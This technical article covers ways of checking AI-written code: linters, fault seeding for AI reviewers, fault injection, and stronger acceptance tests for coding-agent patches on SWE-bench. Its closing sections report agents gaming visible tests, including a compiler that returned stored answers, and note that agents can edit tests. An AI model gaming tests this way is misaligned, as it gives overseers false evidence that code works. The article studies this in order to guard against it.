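Some linter warnings that look harmless still deserve attention in AI-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports very large numbers of unused arguments in Python code from all three models it covers. If a `price` function takes a `member` argument but never uses it, the function may be giving everyone the member discount. A linter can't distinguish an unneeded argument from one whose code is missing, but a reviewer often can.

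Type checkers and similar tools can catch another common mistake of language models, the use of library functions that don't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found invented library features in 8.1% to 40% of models' responses to tasks that required a library. Static tools detected 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model and the tasks, and 16% to 70% of all errors. After reading through cases that no static method could plausibly catch, the researchers put the upper limit for such methods at 48.5% to 77%.

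Tests often catch invented functions too, because the program crashes when it reaches the call. A static tool is most useful for calls that no test executes, such as those in error handling. The tool needs access to the same library versions as the program, or it may treat the library as unknown and accept any call to it.

A type checker can also reject a correct calculation and accept a faulty one. Suppose someone declares that `price` takes and returns whole numbers:

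```
def price(total: int, member: bool) -> int:
    if member and total >= 100:
        return total - 10      # wrong, but passes
    return total
```

The requirement is a 10% discount, so the line should calculate `total * 0.9`. Mypy, a type checker for Python, accepts the faulty version above but rejects the correct formula, because multiplying by 0.9 can produce a fraction, which the declaration doesn't allow. The declaration needs to change to fix this.

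## Seeding faults for AI reviewers and run-time failures

An AI reviewer has no fixed list of rules, so nobody can look up which faults it can detect. *Fault seeding* tests this by planting known faults and counting how many the check reports. Mutation tools are a poor substitute because they make hundreds of tiny changes, each of which would need its own review, and many serious faults span several lines or do harm only when another system fails.

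### Estimating how many faults remain

Gerald Weinberg described the idea of seeding faults in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970) and called it "bebugging". He borrowed it from an air-defence system that showed radar operators artificial events to keep them alert. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, who would know their program contained errors they had not made. Harlan Mills of IBM later used seeding to estimate how many faults were left in a program.

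Suppose someone seeds 50 faults, and a reviewer finds 40 of them as well as 12 real faults that nobody planted. The reviewer found 80% of the seeded faults. If it also found 80% of the others, there were 15 of them and 3 remain:

$$\text{unseeded faults} = \text{unseeded found} \times \frac{\text{seeded}}{\text{seeded found}} = 12 \times \frac{50}{40} = 15$$

This only works if seeded and natural faults are equally easy to find. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the natural faults, the 12 it found came from a total of 30, so 18 remain instead of 3. The estimate of remaining faults will usually be too low, because obvious mistakes are easier to plant than subtle ones.

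The choice of seeded faults can change the detection rate a team measures. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on past bugs. The odds of detection were 2.6 times higher if the bug was visible in the diff than if finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the code. At that ratio, a reviewer that detects 50% of the hidden bugs would detect about 72% of the visible ones. Only 23% of the bugs from one company's private repositories were visible in the diff. A team with similar code that seeded only visible faults would measure a detection rate of about 72% for this reviewer, when its true rate across all bugs was about 55%.

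### How many seeded faults are enough

If a reviewer catches all of 30 seeded faults, its miss rate could still be about 10%, because a reviewer that misses one fault in ten has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9<sup>30</sup>). In general, after *n* faults without a miss, the miss rate could be as high as 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 faults without a miss.

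A single miss among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%. The faults also have to differ, because you learn little more from ten copies of the same mistake in different files than from one.

Small samples are just as imprecise when the result is bad. In *Leaning Into Uncertainty on Code Reviews*, a developer describes a small model that caught none of six bugs in three runs. With only six bugs tested, its true detection rate could still be as high as 39%. But the model reported no problems in a change that charged customers twice, which is reason enough not to rely on it for payment code.

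### Seeding a pull request

Past incidents are the best source of faults to seed, because they show which mistakes the project makes and which ones are expensive. Each fault should be part of a change that looks like ordinary work:

| Past incident | Seeded fault | Change that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members got a discount | The `member` condition is missing | Moving the pricing rules to a new file |
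| Customers paid twice | A retry sends the payment again | Adding retries to the payment client |
| A report left out its last day | `<` instead of `<=` in a date range | Adding a date filter to an export |

Each seeded fault should have a test that fails with the fault and passes without it, to confirm that the fault is real. The reviewer should not be able to see this test or any later commits that contain the fix. Yang and colleagues deleted all later history from their repositories, restricted internet access and did not tell the reviewer that there was a bug.

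The pull request for a seeded fault should include a description claiming that the code works, as a real author's would. Yang and colleagues' bugs included one from the browser-automation project Selenium, where a comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour but the code did not implement it. Every model accepted the faulty condition. A seeded change with no description would not test whether such claims mislead the reviewer.

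Someone also needs to check faults that a language model writes. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares a language model with a rule-based tool on OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. The model used the surrounding code to rewrite how an exception was handled, without a predefined rule for that change. However, its faults were not always single changes, nor were they automatically realistic or reproducible. It helps to ask for one change in behaviour with no unrelated edits, and to save the result so that every reviewer gets the same fault.

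The set also needs clean changes to reveal false alarms. These should be about as large as the faulty ones, or the reviewer could tell the two apart by size alone. The 3-divided-by-*n* rule applies here too, so a reviewer that raises no false alarms on 30 clean changes could still raise one on up to 10% of such changes.

Each change needs several reviews because a model's answers vary. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with about 950 known issues, reports that one model found only 27 of them in every one of its five runs. If the pipeline will run the reviewer once, the results should give the average detection rate per run. A fault that the reviewer catches 40% of the time has a 92% chance of being caught at least once in five runs, so counting it as caught would greatly overstate what a single run detects. Repeated runs also don't enlarge the sample, so ten faults reviewed three times each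 still count as ten.

Researchers could use a seeded set to test whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) suggests giving the same seeded changes to the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one. The paper's data were not enough to test this because they did not identify the models or the true faults.

### Deciding what counts as a detection

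The detection rate for a set of reviews depends heavily on what counts as a detection. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Counting any comment on that file as a detection would give a rate of 80.2%.

The detection rate also depends on how many comments are counted. Of the bugs that people had found before merging, Claude Opus 5 identified 48.3% in its first comment, 79.6% in its first five and 86.0% in its first ten. A developer who reads only the first comment would therefore see fewer than half of these bugs.

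A team should therefore write down its rule before looking at any results. A reasonable rule is that a comment must identify the wrong behaviour and the code that causes it, and must be serious enough to block the merge, because faulty code can still be merged if the comment is only a minor note.

Most benchmarks use another language model to judge which comments match the known bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave the same comments to three such judges. Their rankings of the reviewers were mostly consistent, but the rates differed, so a comparison between two reviewers is only fair if the same judge scores both. Human experts are also an imperfect standard. When three developers labelled 60 comments, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

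### Detection rates in recent benchmarks

These three benchmarks use problems from real projects instead of invented faults.

| Benchmark | Known problems | Strongest result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (October 2026) | Bugs in 1,000 open-source and 800 private pull requests | 71.9% of open-source bugs in the first five comments (Claude Opus 5) | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues (November 2026) | One defect in each of 174 open-source pull requests | About 33% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) | Only the share of useful comments |
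| *SWR-Bench* (2025) | Issues in 500 pull requests, plus 500 clean ones | 35.9% (GPT-5) | About 85% of comments matched no known issue |

Much of the difference between the detection rates comes from the models and the kinds of bugs. Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5-mini on bugs found after merging. It detected 33.4% in the study by Yang and colleagues and 33.7% in the one by Pereira and colleagues. The bugs and setups differed, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the first benchmark is not simply easier. Its best model was much newer, and human reviewers had already noticed half of the benchmark's bugs. Claude Opus 5 detected 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the ones found after merging.

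These rates also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, detected 47.7% of the bugs that Yang and colleagues used, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 in July. Switching to a newer model usually increased the total detected, but some switches also meant that up to 8.9% of the bugs were no longer caught. A team should repeat its own test whenever the model changes, even if the new model is better on average.

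Performance was up to 25.5% worse on private code. The bugs in that code were harder to see in the diff, which explained about a fifth of the gap. The public results may therefore be too optimistic for a company with a large private codebase, and Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a benchmark from their own history.

Most of these researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and their main tests used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, so comparisons between tools call for caution, though the best model came from another company. Vendors' benchmarks of their own products deserve more caution. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, by DeepSource, also a vendor, describes one with 50 pull requests from five repositories, each pull request containing one known bug. With that sample size, a measured detection rate of 60% could mean a true rate anywhere from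 about 46% to 72%. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes another design that adds data on how developers respond to review comments in public projects, though developers can act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

### False alarms from AI reviewers

*SWR-Bench* has the best data on false alarms because half of its pull requests are clean, and it counts any comment on a clean pull request as a false alarm. The best pairing of review tool and model in its main comparison wrote an average of 1.32 comments per pull request, of which 1.10 matched no known issue. The pairing's precision was 16.65% and its detection rate was 23.18%. GPT-5, tested separately with the same tool, detected 65% of the functional problems, such as faulty logic, but its precision was only about 15%.

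Some unmatched comments could be correct reports of problems that people missed. The researchers read 100 unmatched comments about functional problems and attributed 48 to poor understanding of the surrounding code. In one case, the tool warned that a line could fail if a value was not a sequence, although the same commit had created that value as a tuple, which is a sequence. Another 16 comments were too vague to act on.

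Newer models may do better, but the two 2026 benchmarks don't establish this. Yang and colleagues tested no clean changes, and Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. A pipeline that blocked a merge on any comment might block nearly everything. Pereira and colleagues measured how useful the comments were, which was a poor guide to detection. Their judges considered 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would probably trust it far too much to catch defects.

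More instructions or context can make a reviewer worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code for supposedly failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), models detected fewer of the problems that depended on context when they were also given the contents of whole files.

False alarms do more harm when an agent reads the review, because the agent may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer. In *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) points out that a reviewer for the Linux kernel makes the code worse if it catches half of the bugs but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many. To measure this harm, a team can let its agent respond to the comments on clean changes and then run the full test suite again.

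### Production faults that models rarely mention

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a developer's blog post, reports an experiment on faults that appear only in production. Five models, including Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code for ten common backend tasks and then reviewed it. Over 3,000 trials, they mentioned the critical production problem 13% of the time when asked for a general review and 100% of the time when asked about it directly.

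One task used a function that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four. If a service fails for a moment, thousands of clients may wait the same lengths of time and then retry together. The usual fix is *jitter*, a small random change to each wait. Depending on the model, between 4% and 63% of the general reviews mentioned this. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, the models explained the problem and recommended jitter.

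The second task was a scheduler for regular jobs. If two copies of the service are running, both run every job, so customers may get two emails or be charged twice. Four models never mentioned this in a general review, and the fifth did so 8% of the time. In a third task, the code loaded an entire database table into memory, but a review praised it for reading one row at a time.

The 13% and 100% figures measure different things. The question about 1,000 clients nearly gives away the answer, as the post partly acknowledges. A model might also predict disaster for code that already has jitter, which would make its answer useless as a check. Asking the same question about the corrected code would test this. The 3,000 trials also cover only ten tasks, so the 13% depends heavily on which tasks the author chose, and missing jitter is hardly a fault in a script with one user.

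The result suggests that the models had knowledge of these problems but didn't apply it. A general review request that doesn't describe where the code will run is therefore a weak check for production faults. A better prompt would include facts about the system, such as the number of clients and running copies, and questions based on past incidents. Each question needs testing on both faulty and clean changes, because it may produce new false alarms.

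### Making dependencies fail

AI reviewers mostly read code without running it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, only 8% of agents' steps executed any code. *Run-time fault injection* runs the program without changing its code and makes something around it fail. A payment service might time out or return an error, a file might lose half of its contents, or the whole process might stop. This shows whether the tests and monitors detect when the program handles the failure badly.

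This function retries a payment:

```
def pay(client, order_id, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return client.charge(amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed(order_id)
```

A time-out can mean that the payment never arrived, or that it went through and the reply got lost. In the second case, `pay` charges the customer again. Payment services often prevent this with an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the service can ignore repeats. A stand-in for the payment service can simulate the lost reply:

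```
class LostReply:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = 0
        self.charges = {}

    def charge(self, amount, key=None):
        self.calls += 1
        self.charges.setdefault(key or self.calls, amount)
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise TimeoutError     # charged, but the reply is lost

def test_lost_reply():
    client = LostReply()
    pay(client, "order-7", 90)
    assert client.calls == 2
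    assert list(client.charges.values()) == [90]
```

The last assertion fails because the customer has paid 90 twice. If `pay` calls `client.charge(amount, key=order_id)` instead, the test passes. The assertion about `calls` confirms that the time-out happened and that the function retried. Without it, the test could pass because the injected failure never occurred.

A more typical test would raise the time-out before recording the charge. The faulty function passes that test, because its second attempt is then the only one that takes any money. Each kind of failure needs its own test:

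| Injected failure | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out before the charge | One charge after a retry | No retry |
| Time-out after the charge | One charge | Double payment |
| Time-out on every attempt | `PaymentFailed` after three calls | Endless retries or a hidden error |
| "Card declined" | One call and an error | Retrying something that cannot succeed |
| Reply with no payment number | An error | Treating an incomplete reply as success |

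None of these tests would reveal missing jitter, because they involve only one client. A test for jitter could record the waits of many simulated clients and fail if the waits were all the same.

Monitors also need to be tested with seeded faults. A team can make the payment service time out in a *staging environment*, a copy of the live system with test accounts, and see if an alert arrives. A monitor that counts failed payments should react when every attempt times out, but it will miss the double charge because that request eventually succeeds. Catching it would require a different monitor, such as one that compares the number of charges with the number of orders.

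### Crashing AI-written code

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI-written code handles run-time failures. The researchers tested 9,100 solutions by ten models to 24 backend tasks, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. They stopped each working program just before each of its writes, at up to 40 points, then reran it as an operator would. With ordinary prompts, 39% of the working solutions left the data half-updated after at least one crash. The share was 50% for the six smaller models the researchers ran themselves and 26% for the four larger models they used through an online service.

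In one example, a function adds a refund to the customer's account and then marks the order as refunded. If the process stops between the two steps, the customer may have the money while the order still appears unrefunded. Running the function again pays the refund a second time.

Whether this happens depends on a database setting. Python's `sqlite3` library normally starts a *transaction* before the first write. A transaction groups several writes so that the database saves all or none of them. The crash therefore undoes the first half of the refund. In *autocommit* mode, the database saves each write immediately. Django, a popular web framework, uses autocommit by default.

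Mahmud and colleagues ran every database solution in both the normal mode and autocommit mode. Of the solutions that never left the database half-updated in the normal mode, 54% did so in autocommit mode. A crash test in the normal mode would have passed these solutions, even though only the library was protecting the data. Reading the code doesn't always reveal the problem, because a block that starts with `with conn:` looks like a transaction but does not open one in autocommit mode. Running the test again in autocommit mode takes little extra work and shows which passes depend on the setting.

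The researchers also validated their own check before each round of experiments by requiring it to correctly classify 58 reference solutions, including 24 safe and 22 unsafe ones. A team could do the same on a smaller scale by keeping a correct and a faulty version of `pay` and running its failure tests on both.

The study has no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show that models handle crashes worse than people. The 39% also depends on the choice of tasks. Each model gave a single answer without running tests, and an agent that tests its work might do better. But if the agent tests only in the normal mode, it will miss the faults that autocommit exposes.

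Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for crash safety cut the share of half-updated solutions from 26% to 6% for the larger models and from 50% to 37% for the smaller ones. When the larger models were given unsafe code and told that it had failed the requirement, they repaired 85% to 98% of it on the first attempt. Adding the details of the failed crash test raised the average success rate across all ten models by only about 3 points. As in the experiment by Vagabond Research, the stronger models could deal with the problem once told about it. A sentence about crashes and repeated runs therefore belongs in the prompt for any code that moves money or sends messages, and the crash tests can then show whether the model followed it.

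## Acceptance tests for patches written by coding agents

A coding agent's patch for a reported bug usually counts as correct if it passes a few tests for that bug. These tests, called *acceptance tests*, can miss faults in the same ways as any other test. The best evidence on how often they do comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects.

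### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent an issue (a bug report or change request) and the project's code from just before a developer resolved that issue. The agent edits the code without seeing the developer's patch or the tests that came with it. The benchmark then runs those tests and the project's existing tests on the agent's version. If they all pass, the task counts as solved.

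Many repositories accept bug fixes in much the same way, except that the agent may have written the new test. SWE-bench is a more favourable case, because somebody who understood the correct fix wrote the tests. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on strengthening these tests, notes that 93 experienced engineers also manually checked SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks.

However, the developers only needed to confirm that their own patches worked, so they had no reason to rule out every wrong patch that somebody else might write. Suppose an issue reports that `price` has `total > 100` where it should have `total >= 100`. The developer fixes it and adds the test `price(100, True) == 90`. If an agent writes `total > 50` instead, its patch passes this test. It also passes the older tests unless one of them covers a member who spends between 51 and 99.

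### Twenty-five patches with the same mistake

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give a real example from Django. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The password should go into an environment variable, a named value that one program hands to another when it starts it. Environment variables must be text, so the developer converted the password:

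```
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)    # the developer's patch
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd         # the agents' patches
```

Both lines work if the password is `"secret"`, and the developer's test used only text passwords. If the password is the number 123456, the second line leads to an error. Twenty-five agents' patches left out the conversion to text. All 25 passed that test, but they fail one with a numeric password.

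You could argue that users should store their passwords as text, and the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The same doubt applies to every stronger test, which may check something the issue required or only something the developer happened to do.

One coding agent's patch for Django passed its tests without fixing the reported bug. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a new record, so it should appear for anyone with permission to add records. The original complaint was that people who could add records but not change them had no button. The agent's patch required both permissions, so these people still had no button. The patch passed because no test tried a user who could add records but not change them.

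### How SWE-ABS finds wrong patches

SWE-ABS treats the developer's patch as correct and uses a language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, to write more tests in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run. The model writes some tests from the issue, the developer's patch and the developer's tests. A program then lists the changed lines and any lines in the same function or class that exchange data with them or control whether they run. It runs the tests and has the model write more to reach any listed lines that none of them executed.

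In the second stage, a model alters the developer's patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests, much like the test-aware mutants described earlier. The model then writes a test that the altered patch fails and the developer's patch passes. In one task, a file format used "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, to mark a missing value. The altered patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the original tests only used the first two.

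The researchers ran the stronger tests on patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

These figures also give a rough detection rate for the original tests. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. The stronger tests rejected another 2,184. If all these rejections were correct and no faulty patch passed both sets of tests, the original tests caught 64% of the 6,143 faulty patches. The true rate is lower if the stronger tests also missed faults, and higher if some of their rejections were mistakes.

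The table shows how much each step contributed.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch failed | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests against altered patches | 251 | 14.56 points |

Most of the effect came from showing a model the issue and a correct patch and asking it for more tests. Tests written to reach the remaining lines added little, and the tests against altered patches helped more. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task.

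SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, with longer changes and several programming languages, and the best agent solved only 45.89% of its tasks. Its tests turned out to be no stronger, though. In 97 of 150 sampled tasks (65%), the stronger tests rejected a patch that had passed the benchmark's own tests, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the 65% isn't directly comparable with the 50% for Verified.

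### Whether the stronger tests are fair

A stronger test can also reject a correct patch just because it differs from the developer's. SWE-ABS guards against this in several ways. The model looks for assertions that depend on details such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. The developer's patch must pass every test. If an altered patch behaves the same as the developer's but fails a test, the model loosens that test too.

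Despite these guards, when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 whose new tests required specific details of the developer's patch. In one task, pytest crashed when it displayed certain values. The developer's patch fixed the crash and also limited the displayed values to 42 characters. The new tests required that limit, although the issue did not mention one.

The researchers corrected these tests by hand, and the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected versions. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches, so most of the result doesn't depend on the corrections. But a team that runs the tool on its own code without inspecting the tests should expect unfair tests in about one task in ten.

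SWE-ABS also has three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the developer's patch. On the second question, their verdict matched human judgment for 98 of 100 sampled patches. This is encouraging, but a judge that always answered "different" would also match often if nearly all of the sampled patches were different. A patch can also behave differently from the developer's and still do everything the issue asked, so even perfect answers to the second question wouldn't guarantee a fair test.

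The researchers also read 100 of the rejected agent patches and sorted them by cause. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Their list had no category for correct patches, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the 2,184 the tests rejected by mistake. A better way to find out would be to show maintainers a mixture of rejected and accepted patches without the test results.

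### Two other attempts to strengthen the tests

*UTBoost*, which shares two authors with *SWE-ABS*, reports weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same 11,041 patches as their own tool, it rejected only 105, in 10 tasks. That comparison counts a task only if one of those patches fails, which may partly explain why it found 10 tasks rather than 26. *UTBoost* also reports mistakes in how the benchmark read the output of its test runs, which can give the wrong verdict even if the tests are good.

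*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the third tool, PROBE. It also alters the developer's patch, using both fixed mutation operators and a language model. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), it found an altered version that passed the original tests. PROBE then writes new tests and filters them more strictly. It rewrites the developer's patch in ways that preserve its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten version. A model also screens out tests that seem tied to the developer's particular solution.

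That left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks, and they reduced the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The smaller drop may mean that PROBE rejects fewer correct patches, but PROBE may also miss more wrong ones, since it added no tests to more than half of the tasks. Its rewriting step wouldn't have caught the unfair test in the pytest example, because every rewritten version would still have shortened the values to 42 characters. Only the model's screening could have removed that test.

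Li and colleagues also looked at why altered patches survived in 77 tasks. The tests tried too few inputs in 56% of the tasks, missed a path that the patch had changed in 19%, and had weak assertions in 17%. In one case of a missed path, a Django patch had to change the format of a function's output and update a second function that read that output. An agent updated only the first function, and its patch passed because no test called the second. For tests like these, which people write for a known fix, the first thing to add is usually another input.

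### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five AI models to compare their decisions with SWE-bench's scores. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

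The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Some disagreement is normal in code review, and an old patch may not meet today's standards. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores, compared with about 35 points without it.

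The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, so the 24-point figure is less precise than it looks.

The 24 points include patches rejected for reasons other than faults, so they aren't the share of faulty patches that the tests missed. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, and those are missed faults. Others were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code can work correctly, and a test suite that passes it hasn't missed a fault. A linter or an AI reviewer should reject those patches.

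The maintainers may also have accepted some faulty patches, because they were told only that the patches had passed and saw no test results or linter output. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, so the study doesn't rule out that they could have written acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

### Tests that reject correct patches

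METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%, but the result suggests that false alarms are fairly rare in SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

Flaws are much more common among the tasks that models keep failing. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop relying on the benchmark. According to Useful Machines, a blog, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

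One of the developers' own tests in SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen. An issue in the astronomy library Astropy reported a confusing error message. The developer wrote a clearer one, and the test required its exact wording, including the brackets around a list of column names. An agent that wrote an equally clear message in different words would have failed the test.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents supervised by a human confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review by five software engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

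The problems included tests that required details the task never mentioned, descriptions that left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little. The engineers named insufficient testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while SWE-ABS rejected a passing patch in 65% of its sampled Pro tasks. The two figures are based on very different standards. OpenAI was looking for flaws serious enough to make a task's results unreliable, whereas SWE-ABS counted a task if a single patch failed a new test. OpenAI's filter also used failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal an unfair test than a weak one.

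A high score is also hard to interpret if so many tasks are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks. If 30% are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points to that score, so at least 10 must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. Others require a detail that the description leaves out, so a model could pass only by guessing it or by having seen the solution in its training data. OpenAI cited such contamination as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

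In an ordinary project, an unfair acceptance test wastes an agent's time and can make the code worse, because the agent may keep changing a correct patch until it happens to pass. Before an agent starts, someone should compare the test with the issue. If the test requires an exact message, name or order that the issue doesn't mention, they should add it to the issue or remove it from the test.

### When the agent can see the tests

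Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's tests mostly do so by accident, because the agent can't see those tests. In a real project, an agent usually can see the tests and may write code just to pass them, as it can with a security scanner.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect by giving each task two sets of tests. (This is a different group from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, who studied tests written from faulty code.) The agent could see and run one set, which tested each feature separately. The held-out set combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test would do both in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

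$$\text{gap} = \text{visible tests passed} - \text{held-out tests passed}$$

The 30 tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Nearly all agents scored almost full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and held-out scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system chose which version of the program to develop further.

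The gap was usually larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. The 28-point increase for every tenfold increase in size, reported in the paper's abstract, describes the largest gaps, not the average. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Models with better scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

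The table gives some individual results.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that had memorised answers | 97% | 0% |
| An earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The second program returned stored answers for the visible tests and couldn't compile anything else. The earlier version was a real but incomplete compiler. The system kept the one with stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests, so choosing the highest-scoring attempt made the result worse.

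Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores *reward hacking*, meaning that an agent improves its score without doing what the user wanted. That label seems too broad, because the held-out tests are also harder, and an agent that tried honestly but struggled to combine features would have a gap too. When the researchers read some of the programs, they found that features often didn't work together and that deliberate cheating was rare. In both cases, full marks on the visible tests were poor evidence that the code worked, so the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to merge it.

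Claude's C Compiler shows how a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of input. Its developers tested the 186,000-line compiler on a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. It passed 83.3% of 299 held-out tests. It compiled nearly all the valid programs in those tests, and almost all its failures were on programs with errors that a compiler must reject, such as a function call with too many arguments. The 83.3% also overstates how well the compiler does on new tests, because 150 of the 299 came from the same collection.

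Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap in one database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task had only 11 held-out tests, so each was worth about 9 points. In the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. In several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests the agents couldn't get the features to work together even when they were shown tests that checked this.

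The paper also includes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents tried to make programs faster or find better solutions to problems such as scheduling. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, the agent improved the score it could see but not a more realistic measure. The share was 46.8% in the other set of tasks. On the graphics tasks, the visible score became less trustworthy in longer runs, as the gap between success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

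Training can make models more likely to exploit weaknesses in their tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Held-out and protected tests

Held-out tests are the safeguard with the most direct evidence, since they revealed the gaps in SpecBench. They should combine features and include invalid input, because the visible tests often leave these out. Suppose a shop gives members 10% off and delivers orders of 100 or more for free. The visible tests could check each rule separately, and a held-out test could use a member's order of 105, which costs 94.50 after the discount. But the requirement must specify which total counts for free delivery, or the test may reject a correct program.

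The tests also have to stay hidden from the agent. If it gets the full failure message every time, it can work out what the tests check, and after a few rounds they are no different from visible ones. It's safer to run them once, when the agent has finished, and send any failure to a person. If the agent has seen a test's details, that test can be moved to the visible set and should be replaced with a new hidden one.

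In *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models that judged the agents' work detected cheating better than held-out tests did.

An agent that can edit the tests has an even easier way to pass. The simplest protection is for the pipeline to restore the tests from the main branch before it runs them:

```
rm -r tests/
git checkout origin/main -- tests/    # the tests from before the change
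pytest
```

The first command also removes new files, which could otherwise change how the old tests run. The agent's account should not have permission to change the pipeline's settings, or the agent could remove these lines. Test settings outside the `tests` folder need the same protection.

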